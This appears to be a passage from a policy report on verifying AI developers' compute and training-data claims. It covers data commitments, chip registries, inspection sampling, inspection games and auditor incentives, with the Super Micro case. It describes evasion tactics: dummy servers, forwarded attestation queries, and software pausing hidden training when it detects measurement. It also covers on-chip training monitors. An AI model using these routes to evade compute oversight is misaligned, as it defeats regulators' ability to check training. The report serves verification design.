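If the verifier announces which 1,000 passages it has drawn before Tarnfield commits to its data, Tarnfield can replace the five bad ones with articles it did license and pass. If Tarnfield has to deposit the root the day before the announcement, those replacements won't match it. To be safe, Tarnfield would have to replace all 100 million passages in advance, because it wouldn't know which ones would be checked. It could do this by committing to a clean dataset and training on a different one, so the verifier also needs proof that the model was trained on the committed data.

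Tarnfield could timestamp ten datasets and later produce whichever suits it, so the verifier should accept only one root for each model, registered with the verifier. Tarnfield could also claim to have lost the passages that the verifier draws. It may have an honest reason, such as a court order to delete some text, but it should have to record each deletion when it happens rather than when the verifier asks.

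### Why timing matters more than volume

If a verifier asks in June for the logs of a March training run, a dishonest developer has time to fabricate them. By then it knows which figure it has to defend and can generate terabytes of logs that fit. A 32-byte root hash that the verifier received in March constrains the developer more than all of those logs, because the developer sent it before knowing what the verifier would ask.

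This applies to compute as well as data. If Tarnfield had to commit to its estimation method before the run and to its logs daily, it could no longer try two methods and keep the lower figure.

Akgül and colleagues argue for early commitment because tests on a finished model are a weak alternative. They cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a model learned from a particular record, especially if the model is large. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed applying early commitment during training. In Ansari's description of the proposal (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), software on the chip would regularly save the model's internal values, hash them, and store the hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later compare the hashes from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the run. Ansari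 says such schemes still need research and development.

An honest developer that finds a mistake in its dataset can still correct it by filing a new root and keeping the old one. The verifier can then see whether the correction came before or after notice of an inspection.

### How much mixing to allow

Makers of timber and food products have long had to decide how closely a record must follow the physical goods. The International Organization for Standardization's *Chain of custody* (2020), also known as ISO 22095, sets out the options. BSI (2020), Britain's standards body, ranks its five models by strength. The strongest is identity preserved, followed by segregated, controlled blending, mass balance, and book and claim, in which companies trade certificates separately from the goods. According to ISO (2020), the standard covers materials and products but not services as final outputs.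 It therefore suits chips but excludes the chip time that Tarnfield rents to customers, and it applies to text only by analogy.

Under the identity-preserved model, every accelerator in Tarnfield's data halls would be traceable by serial number to the line that packaged it, and every passage in a training batch would be traceable to one web page or one contract. Export control requires this kind of tracing for chips because it depends on knowing where each exported chip went.

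Segregation is looser. Tarnfield would keep lawfully imported chips in one hall and admit no others, without tracking which is which. Its data store would contain only licensed text but would no longer record which publisher supplied each passage. Tarnfield could then show that all the text was licensed, but it couldn't remove one publisher's articles after that publisher's licence expired.

Mass balance allows mixing as long as the totals match. Tarnfield would have to hold as many H100s as it received under licence, but they need not be the same ones, so it could pass 300 to a forbidden buyer and replace them with 300 from the grey market. This might be acceptable under a treaty that only caps total computing power. For data, mass balance means that 10% of the tokens come from licensed text on average over the run, which can support a declared share of a large source but not a claim that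 the developer used no pirated books.

A second part of the standard, ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), covers only mass balance. It sets requirements for the boundaries of a balance in place and time, and for the conversion factors between inputs and outputs. Tarnfield could use either the boundaries or the conversion factors to cheat. If the balance covered all its models for a year, it could train one on no licensed text and make up the total with extra licensed text in another. Or suppose it licensed 3 trillion tokens and 2 trillion survived filtering. If it claimed that the filter removed only a tenth, it could label 2.7 trillion tokens as licensed, although 700 billion of them came from elsewhere.

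### False and missing entries

A chain of custody can preserve a false first entry. If Tarnfield enters a pirated book as "licensed", the Merkle tree preserves that label just as it would a true one. The developer may not know the label is wrong, since even a careful developer can inherit an error from whoever compiled the data. Akgül and colleagues point to the Data Provenance Initiative, which documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. Only a source outside the chain, such as the publisher, can correct the label.

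A chip's serial number can likewise be attached to the wrong object. Prosecutors allege that the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, so they could still match the paperwork. Inspectors checking serial numbers therefore have to test the hardware as well as read the sticker. Ansari mentions that special circuits could identify a chip by tiny variations from its manufacture, but notes that they need more research.

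The chain also cannot show that it includes everything. If Tarnfield bought the 20,000 chips in its unlisted building through a front company, its stock balance would still come to 76,000, and every document behind that figure would be genuine. The chain would also miss a second dataset on an undeclared server.

### Chip registries and signed models in 2026

No government yet runs a registry that follows AI chips from the factory to the scrapyard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes one as part of a scheme for chips that can prove how their owners use them. The registry would list the chips, the data centres, the factories and some of the factories' equipment, with random inspections of each. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. Owners might also have to explain any period when a chip was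 switched off, since they could have tampered with it during that time.

To establish the opening stock, Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registries. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips, but they concede that a government could pressure companies under its control to falsify their records. This is a serious weakness when the reporter is a state, because it may control the customs office, the carriers and the chip factory. Several of the counterparts in the chip table would then no longer be independent of it.

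Ansari rates a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, which helps because the chain starts in only a few places.

The United States has come closest to legislating for a record of advanced chips. The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in the Senate, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end user of each advanced chip sent abroad, and require licence holders to supply the information. A later and more lenient House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic on-site inventories among the acceptable security mechanisms, along with periodic certificates in which a company headquartered in the United States confirms that all its chips are accounted for.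 Such a certificate is a self-report, although Commerce would first have to accept that the company keeps secure control of the chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The defence bill had not yet passed.

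Nvidia has meanwhile built something like a private registry. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). Operators install a small program on their servers that sends data about each GPU to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia has published the program's code so that others can audit it. Joining was optional at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began in November to require the service for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, but it still did not automatically receive location data from every user.

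On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia counts more than 100,000 GPUs as already covered, not much more than Tarnfield's fleet alone, and has disclosed no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also hasn't given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during audits. The service includes attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its own identity, only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Tarnfield's 60,000 H100s belong to the older Hopper generation, so Nvidia would have to rely on what the program reports from Tarnfield's own machines. The service also cannot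 detect a server that doesn't have the program installed. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it earns its revenue from the companies it would be checking.

Signing has advanced further for finished models than for training data. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes. A user can then check whether the model has changed since its developer signed it, but learns nothing about its training data. The EU's documentation form does not require a commitment to the training data either.

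Checkable records probably need a new legal requirement more than new technology. Akgül and colleagues mention MLflow2PROV, a program that extracts a history of data and experiments from common development tools with little extra work. Their own system goes further by using cryptographic proofs as well as commitments, but they tested it on fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model with a comparatively small dataset), not on training a model from scratch with trillions of tokens.

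## Choosing what to inspect when the reporter may cheat

Even with good records, a verifier cannot open all 76,000 of Tarnfield's accelerators or trace 20 billion passages of text to their publishers, so it has to check a sample. If Tarnfield is cheating, it will try to keep the false entries out of that sample.

### How large a sample

Suppose a list has N entries, of which d are false, and the verifier draws n of them at random. Each false entry has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, so it stays out with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The verifier sets this equal to b, the risk it will accept of missing every false entry, and solves for n:

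n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

For a list of 100,000 entries and a detection probability of 95%, b is 0.05.

| False entries on the list | Entries to check | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 | 25,900 | 26% |

The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it ignores that each false entry left out of the sample makes the next one slightly less likely to be left out. For 100 servers with ten dummies among them, it gives a sample of 26, while the exact calculation gives 25. The IAEA also plans its inspections with an approximation. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr explain that the agency considers the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to make up a significant quantity.

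An AI verifier would get d from its tolerance in the same way. If it accepts at most 800 missing H100s, it must check about 285 of Tarnfield's accelerators, and about 2,850 at an operator with ten times as many. A 1% tolerance favours large operators because it allows them more missing chips, but 300 checks would be enough to enforce it at either operator.

A clean sample can show, with a known confidence, that the number of false entries is below some level, but it cannot prove that the whole list is true. If a verifier samples 300 chips from a list of 100,000 and all are good, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,000 are false. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) makes the same point about sampling for pest infestations.

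### Tests that miss a false item

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false item in the sample. If the test catches a false item only with probability q, the sample has to grow:

n ≈ (N/q)(1 − b^(1/d))

With q at 80%, the three sample sizes in the table rise to about 375, 3,700 and 32,400. A very poor test can make the target unreachable. If the test catches only one false chip in five and the list contains ten false chips, a verifier that tests all 100,000 chips still has an 11% chance of missing all ten.

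This correction works only if the test fails independently from chip to chip. A forger who knows how to fool the test will do so on every dummy. If there is a 20% chance that Tarnfield knows how, the detection probability can't exceed 80%, however many chips the verifier examines. A second kind of test would then help more than a larger sample.

Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If a quick test wrongly flags one good chip in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about three chips on average in a sample of 2,950, so the verifier needs a slower, more precise test to recheck flagged chips. The IAEA also combines methods. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers three types of measurement and a way to sample with several methods at once.

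Shavit (2023) does a similar calculation for training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes chips that save occasional snapshots of a model. Here q is the chance that a chip has saved a snapshot. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance of saving at least one. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year at an operator with 100,000 H100s. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they would need to examine about 24,300. Shavit also considers ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. He estimates that 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, could watch these chips for runs of the larger size if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year.

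Shavit's figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the legal threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. To catch runs at the threshold itself, a verifier has to plan for half the size and sample more chips.

### Many small lies

A reporter can spread a lie across all its entries. Tarnfield, for example, could log 3% less work than each rack of servers did. If the verifier measures 25 racks with a random error of 5% each and tests them one at a time, it needs a high alarm threshold to avoid accusing honest operators. At a false-alarm rate of about 2% for the whole inspection, it catches Tarnfield 14% of the time. If it instead averages the 25 differences between measured and logged work, the random error falls to 1%, and it catches Tarnfield 84% of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

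IAEA sampling plans rely on tests of single items. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines the effect of also testing the summed differences, because the sum better reveals small biases spread over many items. AI verifiers should use both tests, since the sum can easily miss a single dummy server.

### Errors that avoid the inspector

A reporter who cheats puts false entries where checks are rare, whereas honest mistakes occur regardless of where the verifier looks. Simple random sampling protects against this because every entry has the same chance of selection, so the 95% detection probability holds wherever the false entries are. If the verifier always skips one remote hall to save a day's travel, Tarnfield can put all its dummies there, and that probability drops to zero.

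Random selection needs a formal procedure. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, the international standard for plant inspection, lists "haphazard" sampling among the non-statistical methods, along with sampling whatever is convenient. An inspector who walks through a data hall and opens racks on a whim is sampling haphazardly, and will probably open few of the racks that are hard to reach.

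Reporters can also learn to recognise an inspection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses the ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines they collected covered only about half their cost, although the rate of checks was close to what theory recommended. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before any checks began.

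As with training data, Tarnfield should commit to its list of chips before the verifier announces the draw. The inspection should follow almost immediately, because an operator with two days' notice of the serial numbers could borrow real chips and relabel them to replace the few dummies in the sample. Shavit similarly wants chips to save their snapshots at random times, because on a fixed schedule the operator could load a harmless model just before each one.

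Tarnfield can't make the draw itself, but it may not trust the verifier to do it either. A state might suspect that a "random" selection keeps landing on its newest data centre because a rival wants to see inside. The two sides can instead make the draw together. Each picks a secret number and deposits a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other picks at random. The side that reveals second could still refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the outcome, so the rules have to treat a refusal by the reporter as a failed inspection.

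A sample drawn from Tarnfield's inventory can't include machines in the unlisted building. The verifier should therefore also sample the manufacturer's sales records in the same way, and pick machines on the floor to look up in the inventory.

Operators might also split a forbidden training run among themselves so that each contributes only a few chips. Shavit worries most about a government forcing several firms to do this. He proposes treating all operators as a single fleet, which requires many more samples and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

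### Simple, stratified and risk-weighted samples

Tarnfield's 76,000 accelerators differ in power. A cheat who wants to fake 800 H100-equivalents can list 800 nonexistent H100s or only 320 nonexistent newer chips, each of which counts as 2.5 H100s. Listing the newer chips is safer for the cheat because fewer false entries are harder to find. A simple random sample would need about 710 chips to be 95% sure of including at least one of the 320.

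Nuclear inspectors also have to choose what to inspect when an operator may cheat. According to Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, the usual IAEA formula assumes that all items in a group have the same weight, but their weights generally vary somewhat. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who exploits this variation by emptying as few containers as possible.

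Stratified sampling divides the list into groups of similar items and draws from each separately. For Tarnfield, the verifier could draw 225 of the 60,000 H100s and 150 of the 16,000 newer chips. Each sample has a 95% chance of catching a fraud of 800 H100-equivalents within its group. If Tarnfield splits the fraud between the groups, its chance of avoiding detection in both is still 5%. The verifier therefore gets the same protection as before by inspecting 375 chips. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, calls it a valuable feature of IAEA sample sizes that detection depends on the total falsified and not on how the operator distributes it.

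Risk-weighted sampling puts more checks where the verifier thinks fraud is more likely. Suppose an operator keeps a tenth of its 100,000 chips in a rented building with poor security, and the verifier takes 200 of its 300 samples there. The verifier will almost certainly find at least one of 1,000 dummies placed in that building. But if the operator puts them in its own halls instead, the chance of finding one is 67%, down from 95% with uniform sampling. An operator that knows the weights will put its dummies where the verifier samples less.

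| Method | Good for | Weakness against a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Lists of similar items, with no idea where the fraud is | A few valuable false items can escape |
| Stratified | Lists with items of different value | The reporter may put items in the wrong group |
| Risk-weighted | Tips, past offences, places that are easy to tamper with | The fraud moves to where the weights are low |

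Sampling weights are safest when they reflect something the reporter can't change, such as the computing power of a chip. A verifier with a good tip should keep the random sample and add inspections to follow up the tip. Some cheating will still occur where it benefits the reporter most. Avenhaus notes that in models of arms control, the best plan puts more inspection effort where violators stand to gain most, and violations concentrate there as well.

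### How much detection deters

A 95% chance of detection is a convention. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, are used to calculate how likely detection must be to make cheating unprofitable. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to arms control studies in the 1960s and survey its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. They treat inspection as extending statistical testing to cases where an opponent acts strategically.

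In the simplest model, which Avenhaus works through, an honest reporter gets zero. A cheat gains g if it escapes and loses F if the inspector catches it. With a detection probability of P, the cheat can expect (1 − P)g − PF. This is below zero, and honesty pays better, when

P > g/(g + F)

Suppose Tarnfield could secretly resell 1,000 H100s, gaining $20 million if undetected and losing $60 million in fines and cancelled contracts if caught. Reselling becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of detection exceeds 20/80, or 25%. The verifier can reach that threshold by checking 22 of the 76,000 accelerators, compared with about 230 for a 95% chance of detection. If Tarnfield would lose only $5 million, the threshold rises to 80% and the sample to about 120.

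But Tarnfield also chooses how many chips to sell. With a sample of 22, selling 1,000 chips no longer pays, but selling 500 does. The gain falls by half to $10 million and the detection probability falls to 13%, so Tarnfield can expect to make more than half a million dollars. A sample of 26 makes sales of any size unprofitable, provided that the loss stays at $60 million. If the fine is instead $60,000 per chip sold, small sales become very hard to deter. Deterring the sale of 100 chips would take a sample of about 220, and deterring the sale of one would take a sample of a quarter of the fleet. A high minimum penalty therefore greatly reduces the amount of inspection needed.

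False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If the verifier wrongly accuses an honest reporter with probability α, and the reporter loses f when that happens, the threshold becomes (g + αf)/(g + F). For example, if a false accusation would cost Tarnfield $10 million and has a 20% chance of happening, Tarnfield's threshold rises from 25% to 27.5%.

False alarms create another problem. If everybody is honest, inspections have only drawbacks, so the verifier is tempted to stop, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. Neither side settles on a single strategy, and the reporter cheats some of the time. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can avoid this by committing publicly and credibly to sufficiently strict inspections before the reporter decides. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the idea to a fixed number of inspections over a period. An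 announced random schedule keeps the reporter honest as long as inspections remain. A verifier should therefore publish how often it inspects, keep the individual draws secret, and never let a reporter know that its last inspection of the year has passed.

Officials have complained that these models insult states by assuming that states might break treaties they have ratified. Avenhaus answers that one can't show honesty is the best choice without working out what happens to a state that cheats.

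### When the threshold doesn't deter

The verifier rarely knows g. It can use grey-market prices to estimate Tarnfield's profit from reselling chips, but nobody can estimate what a state would gain from a secret model that gives it a military lead. If the gain is 99 times the loss, the detection probability has to exceed 99% to deter cheating, and few tests of chips or logs are that reliable.

The penalty, F, is also uncertain. A legal fine deters only if the verifier can prove its case and a government is willing to collect. A treaty body may have no penalty beyond publishing its finding, which a powerful state may ignore. Some states may even accept from the start that they will be detected. If a state needs six months of forbidden training and expects a year of diplomatic argument, it can finish training before the argument ends. The speed of detection then matters more than its probability.

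A law that doubled the fine for false chip reports should also set a minimum number of inspections, because a higher penalty can lead inspectors to inspect less and leave the amount of cheating unchanged. Raising the penalty costs less than inspecting, and the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that very high penalties and very little detection would deter crime best. Spengler recounts an objection by the political scientist George Tsebelis that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed, and not if inspectors also respond to incentives.

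### Auditors in Gujarat

In the inspection game, the inspector is loyal to the public. But in many industries the reporter chooses and pays its own auditor, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this arrangement can fail badly.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hires. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing the certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

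*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the regulator on 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these checks received 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

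Duflo and colleagues sent the same engineers to some of the plants that still used the old system to check the auditors' readings. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

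Reports bunched just below a limit do not prove fraud on their own, because a plant might clean its smoke just enough to pass. In Gujarat, the engineers' readings ruled out this explanation. The AI Office could look for a similar cluster of compute estimates just below 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer may lawfully plan a run to stay under the threshold, so the Office would also need independent estimates for some of those models.

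The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the regulator's rules had changed. Since these were the same auditors, the difference must have come from the incentives. The reform did not make auditors fully honest. For particles, 39% of their readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

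The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The estimate is partly due to a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other, because random checks would do little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and higher pay without checks would still allow bribes.

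### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Gujarat's auditors still arranged their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. Volkswagen automated the same kind of deception in its diesel cars. Regulators tested cars on a laboratory treadmill, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and ran the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

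Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have helped, because each test had almost no chance of exposing the fraud. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in a few cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The company first blamed technical faults, and admitted the deception only after regulators did more tests and threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

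Software can control a data centre's behaviour even more than a car's. If the verifier measures Tarnfield's power use every Tuesday at noon, a scheduler can pause hidden work then. The verifier should vary the time and the method, and take some measurements with equipment that Tarnfield's software can't detect.

### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

The Gujarat results are evidence against letting Tarnfield hire the firm that checks its chips or compute. It would be better for the regulator to accredit auditors, assign them at random, and pay them a fixed fee that covers the real cost of the work. The money could come from a levy that all reporters owe whatever the audit finds. A second team would repeat a random share of the checks without warning, and its results would affect the first auditor's pay and future assignments. Certificates and rotation alone are not enough, since Gujarat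 already had both.

Some of this is harder in AI because few people can audit a large training run, and many of them have worked for AI developers or hope to. Random assignment among four firms does little if all four also sell consulting to Tarnfield, so accredited auditors would have to stop consulting for any company they might audit. Changing auditors often also exposes trade secrets to more people and wastes time while each new auditor learns the systems. Terms of two or three years, with the regulator still assigning auditors, seem a reasonable compromise.

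Repeat checks also work only on things that can still be measured. A second team can recount Tarnfield's chips a week later, but it can't measure last spring's utilisation. For a finished run, it can only repeat the first auditor's work on the committed logs, or re-run parts of the training if Tarnfield kept what that requires.

A reporting state should not choose its own inspectors, but it will probably demand some say over who enters its data centres. States can already refuse individual inspectors whom the IAEA proposes. A treaty on AI could let each state refuse a limited number of inspectors and require that each team be drawn at random from the rest. A state could then keep out a suspected spy but not every strict inspector.

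## Checking accelerator counts

Before anyone inspects Tarnfield's 76,000 accelerators, both sides have to agree on what the number includes. Some are in boxes, some have gone back to the manufacturer, and some are rented to customers.

### What counts as a chip

Suppose Tarnfield ends the year with the chips below. Tarnfield and an equally honest verifier could treat every row differently.

| Chips | Tarnfield's rule | Another honest rule | Change to the reported 100,000 H100-equivalents |
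|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 H100s boxed as spares | Count them, because Tarnfield owns them | Leave them out, because they do no work | −1,500 |
| 400 failed H100s at the manufacturer | Leave them out, because they are gone | Count them until somebody destroys them | +400 |
| 2,000 newer chips on a ship | Leave them out, because they have not arrived | Count them, because Tarnfield has paid | +5,000 |
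| 5,000 H100s rented to a customer | Count them, because they are in Tarnfield's building | Leave them out, because the customer controls them | −5,000 |
| 16,000 newer chips in use | 2.5 H100s each, by peak speed | 2.2 H100s each, by measured training speed | −4,800 |

Depending on the rules, a reporter could truthfully give a total anywhere from 88,700 to 105,400. The difference of 16,700 is about twenty times the limit of 800 H100s suggested earlier.

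The conversion factor can distort the total even more. The newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. Somebody who compared each chip at its fastest format might count a newer chip as five H100s, which would raise Tarnfield's total to 140,000. US export law largely avoids this problem. Its "total processing performance" multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

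The best remedy is a list with one line per physical chip, giving its serial number, model and status, plus a published table of conversion factors. The parties would then agree on how many chips there are, though they may still argue about which lines to add up. A chip in transit should stay on the sender's list until the recipient signs for it, so that exactly one party has to account for it. Each delivery also needs a deadline, because a cheat could otherwise claim for years that its missing chips are in transit. Whoever runs the building that houses rented chips should list them, because inspectors will find them there.

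### An inspection in order

Avellar and Grunewald propose that, before the visit, the operator send its export licence, serial-number list, rack map and delivery logs, along with the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors compare the list with the sellers' records and resolve what they can from the documents. Even a poor list helps, because an inspector who knows only that a site should hold a very large number of chips can still notice if the building is too small for them.

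Once Tarnfield has committed to its list, the two sides jointly draw 300 serial numbers, which should be for individual chips rather than whole servers. Suppose Tarnfield's servers hold eight chips each, and 100 of its 9,500 servers are dummies that stand in for 800 missing H100s. A sample of 300 individual chips has a 96% chance of including at least one of the missing 800. If the inspectors save time by picking 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each, they examine slightly more chips, but their chance of finding a dummy falls to 33%.

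The inspectors look for each drawn chip in its rack. A few will be missing from their slots for good reasons, since technicians move servers. Tarnfield should be able to use a maintenance log that it wrote before the draw to show where each missing chip went. At 20 minutes a chip, four inspectors need about three working days.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number, then confirming their identity through attestation while they are powered on. In attestation, the inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the private key in its hardware, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, replaying an earlier answer would fail.

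A dummy server could still pass by forwarding the inspectors' query over the network to the real chip elsewhere, so the inspectors should disconnect the server from the network and query the chip over their own cable. About six of the 300 chips will be boxed spares. The inspectors have to plug those into a test server too, because if they only read the labels on the boxes, Tarnfield could keep all its dummies in the storeroom undetected.

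**Compare the power draw.** This step comes last because it depends on what the inspectors have learned about the mix of chips. If an H100 at full load draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server, network and cooling, and a newer chip draws 2 kilowatts, Tarnfield's installed chips would draw about 114 megawatts. The same reading would fit 81,000 H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 142,000 if every chip were the newer model.

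Power readings work better for one hall than for the whole fleet. If 800 of the 8,000 H100s in a hall are dummies that draw no power, the hall draws 10% less than the expected 11.2 megawatts when Tarnfield runs it at full load. Across the fleet, the shortfall is only 1%. But a forger can put an electric heater in each dummy, so the inspectors should also run a calculation on the hall's H100s and check the answers.

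Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse checks today, but says no published study gives its false-positive rate for detecting AI training. A verifier would also have to measure its own chip-counting error at sites where it already knows the count.

### What a clean sample establishes

If all 300 chips are present and pass attestation, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 760 of the 76,000 entries are false.

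That limit applies to the number of false entries, not their computing power. If all 760 were newer chips, they would be worth 1,900 H100s. Stratifying the 300 checks by chip type helps. If the verifier draws 180 H100s and 120 newer chips, it has about a 91% chance of catching a fraud of 800 H100-equivalents in either group. A simple random draw would catch a fraud of that size among the newer chips only 72% of the time.

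The result applies only to the day of the inspection, because Tarnfield could truck chips away a week later. The sample also cannot show who used the chips, what they computed, or whether Tarnfield left any off its list.

### How many missing chips are ordinary

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, Tarnfield would replace about 340 chips a year. It returned 400, which is somewhat more but not suspicious, because the rate is based on only about five replacements a year. If staff had replaced ten, the estimate for Tarnfield would be 720. A developer that trains around the clock may also wear out its chips faster than a research centre does.

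But failed chips are replaced, so few are missing at once. If the manufacturer takes a month to send each replacement, only about 28 of Tarnfield's chips will be away for this reason at any one time, and each should have a return record. A sample of 300 has about a 10% chance of including one of them, so one absent chip with matching paperwork is ordinary. An unexplained gap of 800 chips is more than two years' worth of replacements, so saying that the chips broke is not an adequate explanation.

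Operators may point out, correctly, that large clusters suffer far more faults than this. Erben and colleagues' figure of one hardware failure every half hour among 100,000 GPUs comes to about 17,500 a year. But at the research centre's rate, a cluster of that size would need only 450 new GPUs. Most faults seem to end in a restart or the repair of some other part, so operators can't explain an empty slot just by producing a long log of crashes.

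### The Super Micro indictment

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It charges three men: Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant.

*US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege the three men sent American-made servers through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where workers repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Thousands of non-working replicas were allegedly left behind for inspections. Prosecutors say surveillance video shows workers using hair dryers to loosen the labels on real servers and moving the labels to the replicas.

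The alleged deception targeted the manufacturer's own compliance staff as well as the government. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that in December 2025 Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were supposed to be in storage. Those servers were already in China, according to the indictment. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

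Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to defraud the United States. 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* reports that his sentencing is due on 8 September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes the broad account more credible, but it does not prove every detail or that Liaw and Chang are guilty.

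If the allegations are true, the inspection needed closer checks of each chip rather than a bigger sample. If 1,000 of Tarnfield's servers, or 8,000 of its chips, were dummies, a random sample of 30 chips would have had a 96% chance of including at least one. But an inspector who only read serial numbers might not have noticed it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and check their guides' identities against names submitted earlier. The test matters most because a dummy with a real label can pass a careful visual inspection.

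Surprise visits would be of limited help because a dummy can stay in the rack permanently. Spare chips also need their own rules, since an operator can claim that chips are in storage. A verifier could limit the share of a fleet that may stay boxed, or require the operator to power up every stored chip within a few months.

### Checking chips from a distance

Inspectors can't be everywhere, and BIS, the US export licensing office, has a small budget. The table compares on-site visits with three alternatives.

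| Method | Assurance | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
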